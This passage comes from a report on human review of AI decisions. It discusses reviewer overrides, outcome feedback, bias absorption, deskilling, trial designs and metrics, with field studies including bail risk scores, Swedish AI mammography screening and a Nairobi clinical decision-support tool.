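| Overrode the judge and was wrong | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Accepted the judge's verdict, which was right | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Accepted the judge's verdict, which was wrong | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The totals suggest that her overrides are no better than tossing a coin, but the columns are more useful. On refunds, she was initially right in 16 of the 22 disputes but gave way in 6 of them. On deliveries, the judge was right in 24 of 28, and she overrode it in 10 of those. She settled 29 of the 50 disputes correctly, but would have settled 40 if she had kept to her own view on refunds and accepted the judge's on deliveries. That figure is optimistic because it comes from the same cases that suggested the rule, so she should try the rule on the next batch before relying on it.

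### Does feedback make the pair more accurate?

Most studies of people working with AI give participants no outcome feedback. Berger and colleagues re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. A typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice, and only 10 of the 74 gave any participants outcome feedback. Berger and colleagues also cite a separate survey in which 6 of 124 studies gave such feedback.

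They compared how well a person and an AI performed together with how well the better of the two performed alone. They measured the gap using Hedges' g, which expresses it in standard deviations. If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.31 means the pair scored about 3 points below the better of the two working alone.

| Studies | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
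|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Those in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. With explanations but no feedback, pairs clearly did worse than the better party. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than it, although the interval includes zero. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

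Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can find out whether to believe them. This fits experiments by Jain and colleagues, in which the AI's reasoning made raters less accurate whenever the AI was wrong. A reviewer who never learns the outcome can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds.

But the result is a correlation. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. For example, their tasks may have suited people better than the AI, and human–AI pairs tend to do well on such tasks anyway. Berger and colleagues added each characteristic recorded in the original meta-analysis to their model, one at a time, and the direction of the result never changed. But several differences acting together, or one that nobody recorded, could still explain the result. The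 positive figure is also based on only 24 estimates from four papers.

The benefit could also be larger than these figures, because most of the studies averaged performance over all cases, including the early ones, before anyone had learned anything. In three datasets that recorded every case in order, participants gradually came to side with a more accurate AI, but only if they had informative signals.

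### Experiments in which both sides learned

*Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* describes Fusion, a system built so that an expert and a machine-learning model could learn from each other. Both classified messages from online forums about drug trafficking and hacker attacks, exchanged feedback on the classifications and adjusted how they represented the subject. The model could take on context that only the expert knew, and the expert could learn from patterns that the model had found. Fusion's developers then tracked both the people and the models over eight of these cycles in two experiments.

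In later work on hacker forums, the same group reported that detection and the experts' understanding of the threat both became more accurate over time. The researchers assessed that understanding from concept maps, which are diagrams of how the experts thought hackers' abilities, aims and behaviour fit together. Bar-Ilan University also lists an application to extremist influencers on the darknet.

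A concept map records what an expert believes, so an improved map is weaker evidence than a higher score against outcomes. Outcomes such as arrests are rare in this line of work. An expert and a model that keep adjusting to each other could converge on the same mistake. People who classify messages for eight rounds may also improve through practice alone, so showing that the exchange with the model helped requires comparing them with people who practised without it.

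Cha (2025), in *Human as a Knowledge Augmenter in Human–AI Interaction*, made such a comparison with 127 doctors, none of them radiologists. Some had to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, and others had to tell fluid on the lungs from pneumonia. Over four rounds, each doctor took a test, studied seven other X-rays for 12 seconds each, and then labelled 30 images, which Cha used to retrain a small neural network. About half of the doctors, chosen at random, saw the seven study images with the correct labels, while the rest saw similar images without labels.

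The two groups performed equally well at the start. By the last test, the doctors who had seen labels were ahead by 0.77 standard deviations on the first task and 1.01 on the second, after viewing only 21 labelled images for about four minutes in total. Networks trained on the labels these doctors produced were also ahead, by 0.55 and 1.02 standard deviations. Because the doctors were randomly assigned to get feedback or not, this is the clearest evidence here that correcting reviewers can improve the model they correct.

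Each test in the experiment had only 20 images, and the networks stayed below 65% accuracy on the harder task. The doctors had about three years' experience on average, and a specialist who is already good at the task would probably gain much less from 21 examples. The labels in the two X-ray collections come from radiologists' reports, so they are expert opinions and not independent outcomes.

### Physicians who had the evidence and still followed the label

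Prompt, accurate feedback doesn't always work. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 223 physicians to treat fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of each doctor's 60 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was meaningless, since the drug's effectiveness was the same in both groups. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

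| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 70 | 68 |
| Rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

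In the first experiment, the doctors' average rating was almost exactly right for the patients classified as less sensitive and too high for the others. In the second, they believed that a useless drug worked for both groups, and believed it more strongly where the AI had recommended the drug.

The doctors' treatment choices were part of the difficulty. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and about 16 of those recovered. Of the seven or so left untreated, about five recovered too. She could discover that the drug did nothing only by comparing the two recovery rates, but by following the AI she had left too few patients untreated to estimate their rate well. This can't be the whole explanation, though. She treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, which is a reasonable comparison, and still rated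 the drug at nearly half the maximum score.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have been acting sensibly. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them that the AI was unproven, and medical training encourages doctors to follow established classifications. That could excuse their treatment decisions, but it is a weaker excuse for their ratings, because they had seen all the relevant evidence. The researchers recruited the doctors online and took their word that they were doctors. The experiments also had no group without labels. An earlier study of the general public found the same pattern without presenting the classification as an AI's, so the problem may be trust in labels of any kind.

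Asking reviewers how much they trust AI would not have identified those at risk. In the first experiment, neither the doctors' general attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this system's reliability predicted how they treated patients.

Review teams get feedback one case at a time, but the pattern appears only in the totals. A table of recovery rates with and without treatment for each of the AI's labels would have made the error easy to see, though Vinas and colleagues didn't test one. The team also has to make sure the table includes both treated and untreated cases for each label. If reviewers always follow a model's advice on some kind of case, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise, so the team should sometimes withhold the advice when that is safe.

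### Absorbing the model's bias

A reviewer who sees the model's verdict after each of her own also gets feedback, though not from an outcome. Glickman and Sharot showed in late 2024 how this can change her judgement. Their participants looked at groups of 12 faces and said whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. They chose "sad" slightly more often, 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers exaggerated this bias and chose "sad" 65% of the time.

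New participants then gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change their minds. Over time, their first answers shifted too, from about 50% "sad" to about 56%. Seeing other people's answers did not have a comparable effect, partly because people were less biased than the network. In another task, an accurate algorithm made participants more accurate. People apparently learn from the verdicts they see repeatedly, whether or not those verdicts are correct.

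A blind first verdict protects a reviewer from the influence of the model's verdict on the current case, but not from the influence of those she saw on earlier cases. If her blind verdicts move towards the model's over several months, she may be improving or absorbing its bias, and developers can tell which only by checking her verdicts against outcomes. If they retrain the model on her labels, the error can also grow, because they would be treating any bias she picked up from the model as human judgement.

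The experiments were short, and participants had to judge by impression whether faces were slightly sad or slightly happy. A software engineer who can run the code has better grounds for resisting a biased model. The risk of adopting the model's bias is greatest when reviewers rely mostly on impressions and the only feedback they get is the model's view.

### Losing the ability to judge alone

If a model does part of the judging, reviewers may also get worse at that part. The most discussed evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopy. The AI marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of patients in whom she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies without AI, this share fell from 28.4% in the three months before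 the centres introduced the system to 22.4% in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The drop of 6 percentage points is too large to attribute to chance alone (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), but other things changed between the two periods the researchers compared. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed, or the patients may have been healthier. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with the AI, which is also lower than their rate without it in the first period. Randomised trials have usually found that such systems raise detection, so a change in workload or patients probably accounts for some of the fall. A general decline in the doctors' attentiveness could also explain this pattern.

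To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months and then test them all without it. Three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. If the effect is real, the doctors may have lost a habit of searching more than knowledge, and that habit might return fairly quickly with practice.

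How much skill people lose presumably depends on how much of the work they still do. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) group professionals by whether they or the AI decide what to do and how to do it. They call those who left both decisions to the AI self-automators, and report that the effects on expertise differ between the groups. A reviewer who only confirms verdicts is close to a self-automator, even if she officially has the final say.

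### Trust after correcting a model

Correcting a model can also distort a reviewer's view of how good it is. An earlier study by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, found that people who corrected a face-detection system trusted it less and underestimated its accuracy, whether the system was improving, getting worse or staying the same. This is probably because people remember the errors they spent time fixing.

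Their 2026 experiments give this only partial support. In the first, 107 people reviewed 90 images from a simulated face detector whose accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. Those who redrew boxes were more inclined to think the system had got worse, but the difference between the groups' estimates of its accuracy was borderline, and their trust ratings did not differ detectably. Telling people that the system was learning from their corrections made no difference. Two of the four conditions reused participants from the earlier study, so this experiment was not an independent replication.

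In two further experiments, 144 online workers and 94 students checked a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some of them also corrected the program's list of the most relevant words. This time, corrections had no detectable effect on participants' trust in the program or their estimates of its accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that choosing relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so participants felt they were teaching the program their own view rather than correcting its mistakes. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

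The participants' sense of progress was unreliable in all three experiments. They thought the face detector was getting worse and the text program was getting better, although the accuracy of both stayed constant. Reviewers' impressions are therefore a poor way to decide whether an update has worked.

Routing makes the problem worse, because it sends reviewers the cases where the model's confidence is lowest. A reviewer who sees only those cases could easily conclude that the model is hardly better than chance, and start overriding it on cases where it is usually right. She needs to know the model's accuracy on both the cases she reviews and the ones she never sees.

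### A feedback schedule for a review team

The schedule below is for a team of ten people who each review about 500 outputs a week. Nobody has tested this combination, and the numbers are starting points.

| When | What the reviewer does or sees | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before live work | 60 past cases, of which the model got a third wrong. She judges each one blind, sees the model's verdict, decides, and gets the answer at once | She learns which kinds of case the model gets wrong |
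| Every day | Three planted cases, with the answer as soon as she has decided | Prompt feedback, even if real outcomes take months |
| Every week | 20 past cases without the model, half of them faulty, with no answers afterwards | Keeps up her own judgement and shows whether it is declining |
| As outcomes arrive | Her misses and false alarms, the cue in each case, and some difficult cases she got right | She can change how she judges |
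| Every month | Her overrides sorted by kind of case, the model's accuracy on routed and unrouted cases, and what the team did with her corrections | Patterns that single cases don't reveal |
| After a model update | 20 new cases that compare the old and new versions, and a fresh set of totals | What she learned about the old version may no longer apply |

The daily and weekly cases add 35 judgements to her 500, or 7%. The model is wrong more often in the first exercise than in ordinary work, so the team should tell her the real error rate before she starts.

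The team withholds the answers to the weekly cases so that it can use the same cases to measure her again. For the same reason, it should draw its teaching cases from a separate pool. Ten faulty cases a week are far too few to show a small decline in one reviewer, but ten reviewers together make about 1,300 judgements on faulty cases in a quarter. If they catch about 70% of the faults, and the cases are equally hard in both quarters, the team can measure a change from one quarter to the next to within about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a fall as large as the one in the Polish centres.

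Reviewers also need the model to stay the same long enough for them to learn its habits. Orange, the French telecoms company, describes a University of Washington study in which 14 people controlled a cursor through muscle signals while an algorithm learned to interpret them. If the algorithm adjusted too quickly, performance suffered and the people learned less. Moving a cursor is very different from judging an output, so the study doesn't show how often a review team should update its model. But the example of refund and delivery answers gives a rough minimum time between updates. If a reviewer needs to learn the outcomes of about 50 cases of each kind to recognise where the model is weak, and she learns ten a week, a model updated every month will always change before she has learned its weaknesses.

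## Testing whether corrections improve outcomes

Feedback, routing and second reviews all cost money. To find out whether they are worth it, a team has to compare the decisions it gets with the ones it would have got without them.

A test of whether corrections improve outcomes needs at least three scores, for the model alone, the person alone and the two together. All three should come from the same cases and be measured against an outcome that neither the model nor the person controls. Whether a customer reopens a support ticket is such an outcome, unless the reviewer who approved the answer can also close the ticket.

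*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) points out that studies of people working with generative AI often don't test the model alone. Such a study might find that doctors do better with an AI than without it, but miss that the AI would have done even better by itself.

A team that stores the model's verdict, the reviewer's blind first verdict and her final decision can score all three in a single round of review. But the reviewer may take less care over a first verdict she expects to revise, and months of working with the model may have changed how she judges without it. For comparison, some reviewers should therefore work without any help.

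Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, choose the rule for when people step in that reaches a target accuracy with the least human review on one set of cases, then test it on separate cases. They tried this with 16 AI agents that checked patients' records. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate alone (72.8% and 72.5%), but to reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

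### What overrides are worth

Call the share of the model's errors that reviewers correct the fix rate, and the share of its right answers that they turn into wrong ones the spoil rate. Then:

net value of overrides = share of model errors × fix rate − share of right answers × spoil rate

The calculation is the same as for challenging a model with "Are you sure?", except that a person changes the answer. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and reviewers fix half of its 100 errors. They gain 50 right answers, so accuracy falls only if they also spoil more than 50 of the 900 that were already right, or 5.6%. If the model is right on 980 cases, fixing half of its errors gains 10, and accuracy falls if reviewers spoil more than 10 of the 980, or 1%.

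| Model's accuracy | Highest tolerable spoil rate if reviewers fix half the errors | If they fix a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 98% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Reviewers who helped last year's model can therefore harm this year's without having become any worse.

A reviewer who fixes half of a model's errors may be doing no better than chance. Replacing the model's yes-or-no verdicts with coin tosses would also fix about half of the errors, but it would make about half of the right answers wrong. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) describe a 2021 experiment with a similar result. A program detected lies in written statements with 69% accuracy. When people could overrule or adjust its verdicts, accuracy fell to about the level of chance.

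Loconte and colleagues ran their own test with 373 people, using statements whose writers had said whether they were lying. Some participants saw verdicts from an AI that was right 89% of the time, and others saw verdicts from one that was right 54% of the time. When participants changed the verdicts, accuracy either fell or stayed the same. They disagreed with the AI most when it was very confident that someone had lied, perhaps because people are reluctant to call others liars. The AI was fictitious and its stated confidence was random, so the experiment doesn't show how people would use an informative confidence score.

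The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. If reviewers of the 98% accurate model fix half its errors but spoil 3% of its right answers, they fix 10 cases in 1,000 and spoil about 29. This lowers accuracy by nearly 2 percentage points, but it still reduces total harm if the errors they fix are, on average, more than three times as harmful as the ones they introduce. A team should decide how much weight to give each kind of error before it sees the results.

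The margin of error depends mainly on how many cases the reviewers change. Suppose reviewers of the 90% accurate model fix half its errors and change 2% of its right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 3.2 percentage points. In a test of 1,000 cases, they would fix 50 answers and spoil 18, and the margin of error would be about 1.6 points either way. With 200 cases, it would be about 3.6 points, which is too wide to distinguish the gain from zero.

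### Randomising cases, reviewers or sites

If reviewers choose when to ask for help, they will ask about the hard cases, and the help will look worse than it is. A team can avoid this by assigning help at random, whether by case, by reviewer or by site.

Randomising by case is the most precise design because each reviewer serves as her own comparison. But it assumes that help on one case doesn't affect how she judges the next. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) explain how this assumption can fail. Someone who uses a tool for months may come to trust it too much, start ignoring its alerts, or learn when it is reliable, and her unaided judgement may change too. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with the problem.

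The invented figures below show the share of cases a team's reviewers get right, depending on their past experience with a tool and whether they have it today.

| Past experience | With the tool today | Without it today |
|---|---|---|
| Never used it | 82% | 70% |
| Used it for months | 78% | 62% |

In this example, giving everyone the tool permanently would raise accuracy from 70% to 78%. Wang and Baiocchi call this 8-point gain the global effect. They divide it into an immediate effect, a gain of 12 points on first use, and a habituation effect, a loss of 4 points as people get used to the tool. They also define a skilling effect, the change in unaided judgement, which is a loss of 8 points.

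If the team now randomises by case, and occasional use changes people as much as constant use does, it will compare 78% with 62% and report a gain of 16 points, twice the real gain. The estimate is too high because reviewers have become worse at working without the tool. If using the tool had instead improved their unaided work, the trial would have understated the tool's value.

Randomising by reviewer correctly answers the main question, but it can't separate the other effects. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring them with a trial in which some reviewers always have the tool, some never do, some start at staggered dates and others stop at staggered dates. The reviewers who stop would provide the evidence on lost skill that the before-and-after comparison in the Polish colonoscopy centres could not. This design widens the margin of error on the global effect because fewer reviewers stay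 in the two constant groups. It also assumes that the algorithm stays the same, so a team should freeze its model during the trial.

Reviewers who share an office may pass on what they learn from the tool, which makes the two groups more alike and hides part of the tool's effect. Randomising by office prevents most of this. But a team with six offices then has only six units to compare, so one unusual office can decide the result.

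### Why 5,000 judgements may count as 200

In a trial randomised by reviewer, the judgements of one person are not separate pieces of evidence. A strict reviewer is strict all week. If she happens to be in the group with the tool, all of her judgements push the result in the same direction. The usual correction is:

effective number of judgements = judgements ÷ (1 + (judgements per reviewer − 1) × correlation)

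The correlation measures how alike one reviewer's results are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different reviewers, and 1 if they are all the same. If ten reviewers each judge 500 outputs and the correlation is 0.05, their 5,000 judgements carry about as much information as 193 independent ones. Doubling the outputs per reviewer raises this only to 196, while doubling the number of reviewers raises it to 385.

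Repeated runs of a model on the same case can also make evidence look stronger than it is. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), Kwon compared ways of using AI to review code, with eight cases and three runs per case. One method found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. If the 24 runs were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1.7% of the time. But the three runs on a case usually all succeeded or all failed. The first method did better on five cases and tied on three. Five differences would all go in the same direction by chance 6.25% of the time, so this is weak evidence. More runs on the same eight cases would not have strengthened it much.

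### Outcomes that appear only for some decisions

A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether jailing him was necessary. A team that checks outcomes only for released defendants can find mistaken releases but not unnecessary detentions. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also arises when a moderator deletes a post that might have been harmless, or when a bank refuses a loan.

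*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that random assignment solves part of this problem. The researchers ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge at a first hearing either releases a defendant on a promise to return or requires a cash deposit. For randomly chosen hearings, the judge also received a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history. Some defendants who had to pay a deposit did so and went free, but nobody could observe what they would have done without that requirement.

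The method is easiest to follow with invented numbers for two groups of 1,000 defendants:

| | Without the recommendation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a promise, came to court | 640 | 620 |
| Released on a promise, missed court | 160 | 130 |
| Had to pay bail, so unknown | 200 | 250 |

The judge makes an error if she releases someone who misses court, or demands bail from someone who would have come anyway. With the recommendation, she made 30 fewer errors of the first kind. Because chance decided who was in which group, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would come to court on a promise. The judge released 20 fewer of these people in the group with the recommendation, so 20 more must have faced bail unnecessarily. The recommendation therefore prevented a net 10 errors per 1,000. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many of the 200 or the 250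 would have come to court.

The calculation requires that the recommendation affect defendants only through the judge's decision, so the judge must not tell them about it. In this form, it also treats a missed court date and an unnecessary bail demand as equally bad. The method allows other weights, which someone has to choose.

The actual recommendations did not reduce the judge's errors, but they did change some decisions. The judge's decisions matched the score's recommendation in 69.9% of hearings when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had.

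### Bounds and the luck of which judge is on duty

No court in the trial let the score decide alone, so its accuracy has to be estimated from cases where the judge's decision differed from the one the score indicated. This happened in 284 of the 943 hearings without a recommendation. In 195 of these, the judge released someone when the score indicated bail, and the outcome is known. In the other 89, the judge required bail when the score indicated release, and the outcome is missing.

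The researchers can still work out the best and worst cases for the score. In the best case, all 89 would have come to court, and following the score would have avoided 89 errors. On the 195 known cases, following it would have avoided an error for each person who missed court and caused one for each person who came. So if 52 or fewer of the 195 missed court, the score makes more errors than the judge even in the best case. The range between the two cases is called a bound. Ben-Michael and colleagues obtain tighter bounds by also using the hearings in which the judge saw the recommendation.

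They found that decisions based on the score alone had significantly more errors than the judge's decisions, whether or not the judge saw the score, when the outcome was a missed court date or a new violent crime. Relying on the score alone would too often have required bail from people who would have caused no trouble. Decisions by a large language model were also worse than the judge's. These outcomes are all events, although a new crime is counted only if the authorities find out about it. The trial randomised by case, so seeing the score in some cases could have changed how the judge decided the others. According to Wang and Baiocchi, an earlier analysis of the trial found no such effect, but the test may have been too weak to detect it.

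When nobody will randomise advice, researchers can compare judges instead, because defendants often get whichever judge is on duty. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants and 6 of them miss court, while a lenient judge releases 80 and 12 miss court. If defendants were assigned to judges by chance, the 20 extra people the lenient judge released account for the 6 extra missed court dates, a rate of 30%. Researchers can compare this rate with the risk score's predictions for such people. This assumes the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, which may be false if they worry about different things.

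*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used quasi-random assignment to study judges who could override a bail algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. The Dane County judge's good result is compatible with this, since it comes from a different score and the judge may be unusually good. An average over all reviewers can hide a few whose overrides are valuable, so a team should calculate the net value of each reviewer's overrides once it has enough cases.

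Some overrides serve a purpose that the outcome doesn't measure. Stevenson and Doleac studied judges in Virginia who saw risk scores when sentencing. The scores changed who received long sentences, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges remained lenient with young defendants, whom the scores rated as high risk. Measured by reoffending, that leniency is a mistake, but a judge may think that young people are less to blame for their crimes, and data on reoffending can't show whether that justifies a shorter sentence.

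### Does the reviewer know anything the model doesn't?

A reviewer can be less accurate than the model and still have useful information. She may have spoken to the customer, for instance, while the model saw only the written complaint. Alur and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for this. For yes-or-no verdicts, it amounts to the following:

1. Find pairs of past cases that look the same to the model, because all of its inputs are the same or nearly so.
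2. Keep the pairs in which the reviewer flagged one case and passed the other, and in which only one of the two turned out to be faulty.
3. Count how often she flagged the faulty one.

A reviewer who knows nothing beyond the model's inputs will pick the faulty case in each pair about half the time. If she picks it in 28 of 40 pairs, the probability of doing at least that well by chance is under 1%. The full test involves randomly swapping her verdicts within pairs many times and counting how often the swapped verdicts are at least as accurate as the real ones.

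Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors who decided whether to admit patients with bleeding in the gut. The doctors' decisions contained information that a standard risk score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate. Letting doctors freely overrule such a score could lower accuracy, but removing them would lose that information. A third option is to give the model the doctor's blind judgment as another input, weighted as much as past outcomes justify.

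The test requires that the reviewer's decision not change the outcome. This is hard to guarantee in a hospital, where admitting a patient may prevent the harm that the doctor feared. If the paired cases are only roughly alike, the reviewer may just be noticing a difference that was also in the model's inputs. With few pairs, the test will often fail to detect knowledge that the reviewer does have.

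### What separated gains from losses

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people, the AI and the two together performed. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), so on average the experiments did not show complementarity, which is a combined accuracy higher than the better party's.

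| Experiments | Pair compared with the better party alone, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| People better than AI alone | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |

The largest difference was between experiments in which the AI alone did better than people alone and those in which it did worse. One set of experiments shows this clearly because it used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for each task. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by copying its answers. When they had to identify birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which means they corrected at least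 63% of its errors.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. A simpler possible explanation is that someone who is right 81% of the time will more often have the right answer when the AI is wrong than someone who is right 55% of the time, even if both are equally bad at judging when to trust it. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

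Results were better for creative tasks than for decisions, but only 34 results came from creative tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 is also too uncertain to rely on. Explanations and stated confidence made no detectable difference on average, although the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues suggests that explanations may help when people learn the outcomes.

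The average loss may be slightly exaggerated because each experiment compares the human–AI pair with whichever of the two scored higher alone, and that higher score probably includes some good luck. The gain over people alone is probably exaggerated too, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies with such gains were more likely to be published. The experiments also predate today's models. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and adding a person lowered performance on tasks of that kind in these experiments.

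### Breast screening in Sweden

Laboratory experiments can't show whether patients are better off. One of the largest field trials to measure patient outcomes is MASAI, in which Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1–9 and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

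*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) used interval cancer as its main outcome, meaning a cancer that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This outcome doesn't depend on the opinion of whoever read the scan. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18).

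The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the cancer rate by more than 20%. The data rule out a rise of more than about 18%, so the trial succeeded. The data do not establish the 12% cut in the AusDoc headline, because the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, so even an unchanged cancer rate would be a useful result.

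Screening with AI also found 29% more cancers, and sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with no increase in false alarms. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, followed by 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. So screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Many of the remaining extra cancers may be tumours that the next screening round would have caught, and some may never have caused any harm. Finding harmless tumours raises measured sensitivity just as finding dangerous ones does. If the extra cancers were early finds, the group screened with AI should have fewer cancers in the next round.

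MASAI compared two complete screening arrangements. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists' overrides improved on the AI's verdicts.

### Clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge for a serious one. The officer still makes the final decision.

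*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reported on 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the tool ran in the background and logged the alerts it would have shown. Physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of visits without knowing who had used the tool. A year later, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reported a second trial, with 103 randomly assigned clinicians and 9,691 patients in 16 clinics.

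| Study | Outcome | Event or opinion | Result with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Diagnostic errors | Physicians' opinion of the notes | 16% fewer |
| Korom and colleagues | Treatment errors | Physicians' opinion of the notes | 13% fewer |
| Korom and colleagues | Patient not feeling better | Patient's own report | 3.8%, against 4.3% (could be chance) |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | Physicians' opinion of the notes | Odds 1.74 times as high |
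| Agweyu and colleagues | Treatment failure within 14 days | Mostly events, classified by physicians | 2.2%, against 2.0%; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Hospital admission or death | Event | 14 patients, against 17 (could be chance) |

The clear improvements are all in how reviewers rated the notes. The physicians could only judge what the officers had written, and the tool prompts officers to write down missing details. An officer who treated patients as before but kept fuller notes could score better. The tool may well have improved care too, but these ratings can't distinguish better care from fuller notes. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the visits, its ratings showed larger reductions in errors than the physicians' did, 19% for diagnosis and 22% for treatment. GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer as the model behind the tool and may be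 biased towards similar answers. OpenAI also funded this first study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

Treatment failure in the second trial is closer to a true outcome. It includes cases where patients returned with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or died. But it also includes missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, which are matters of judgement. Two physicians classified each case without knowing whether the officer had the tool.

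The result is hard to interpret because failures were slightly more common with the tool in the raw figures, but the adjusted odds ratio favours it. The adjustment allows for differences between clinics and between officers, which matters because the groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, officers with the tool saw 329 of the trial's patients and those without it saw 24. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are more likely to get worse, the raw totals mix the effect of the clinic with the effect of the tool. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but a result that depends so heavily on the adjustment deserves caution.

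The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. They estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as death or hospital admission would take more than 100,000 patients.

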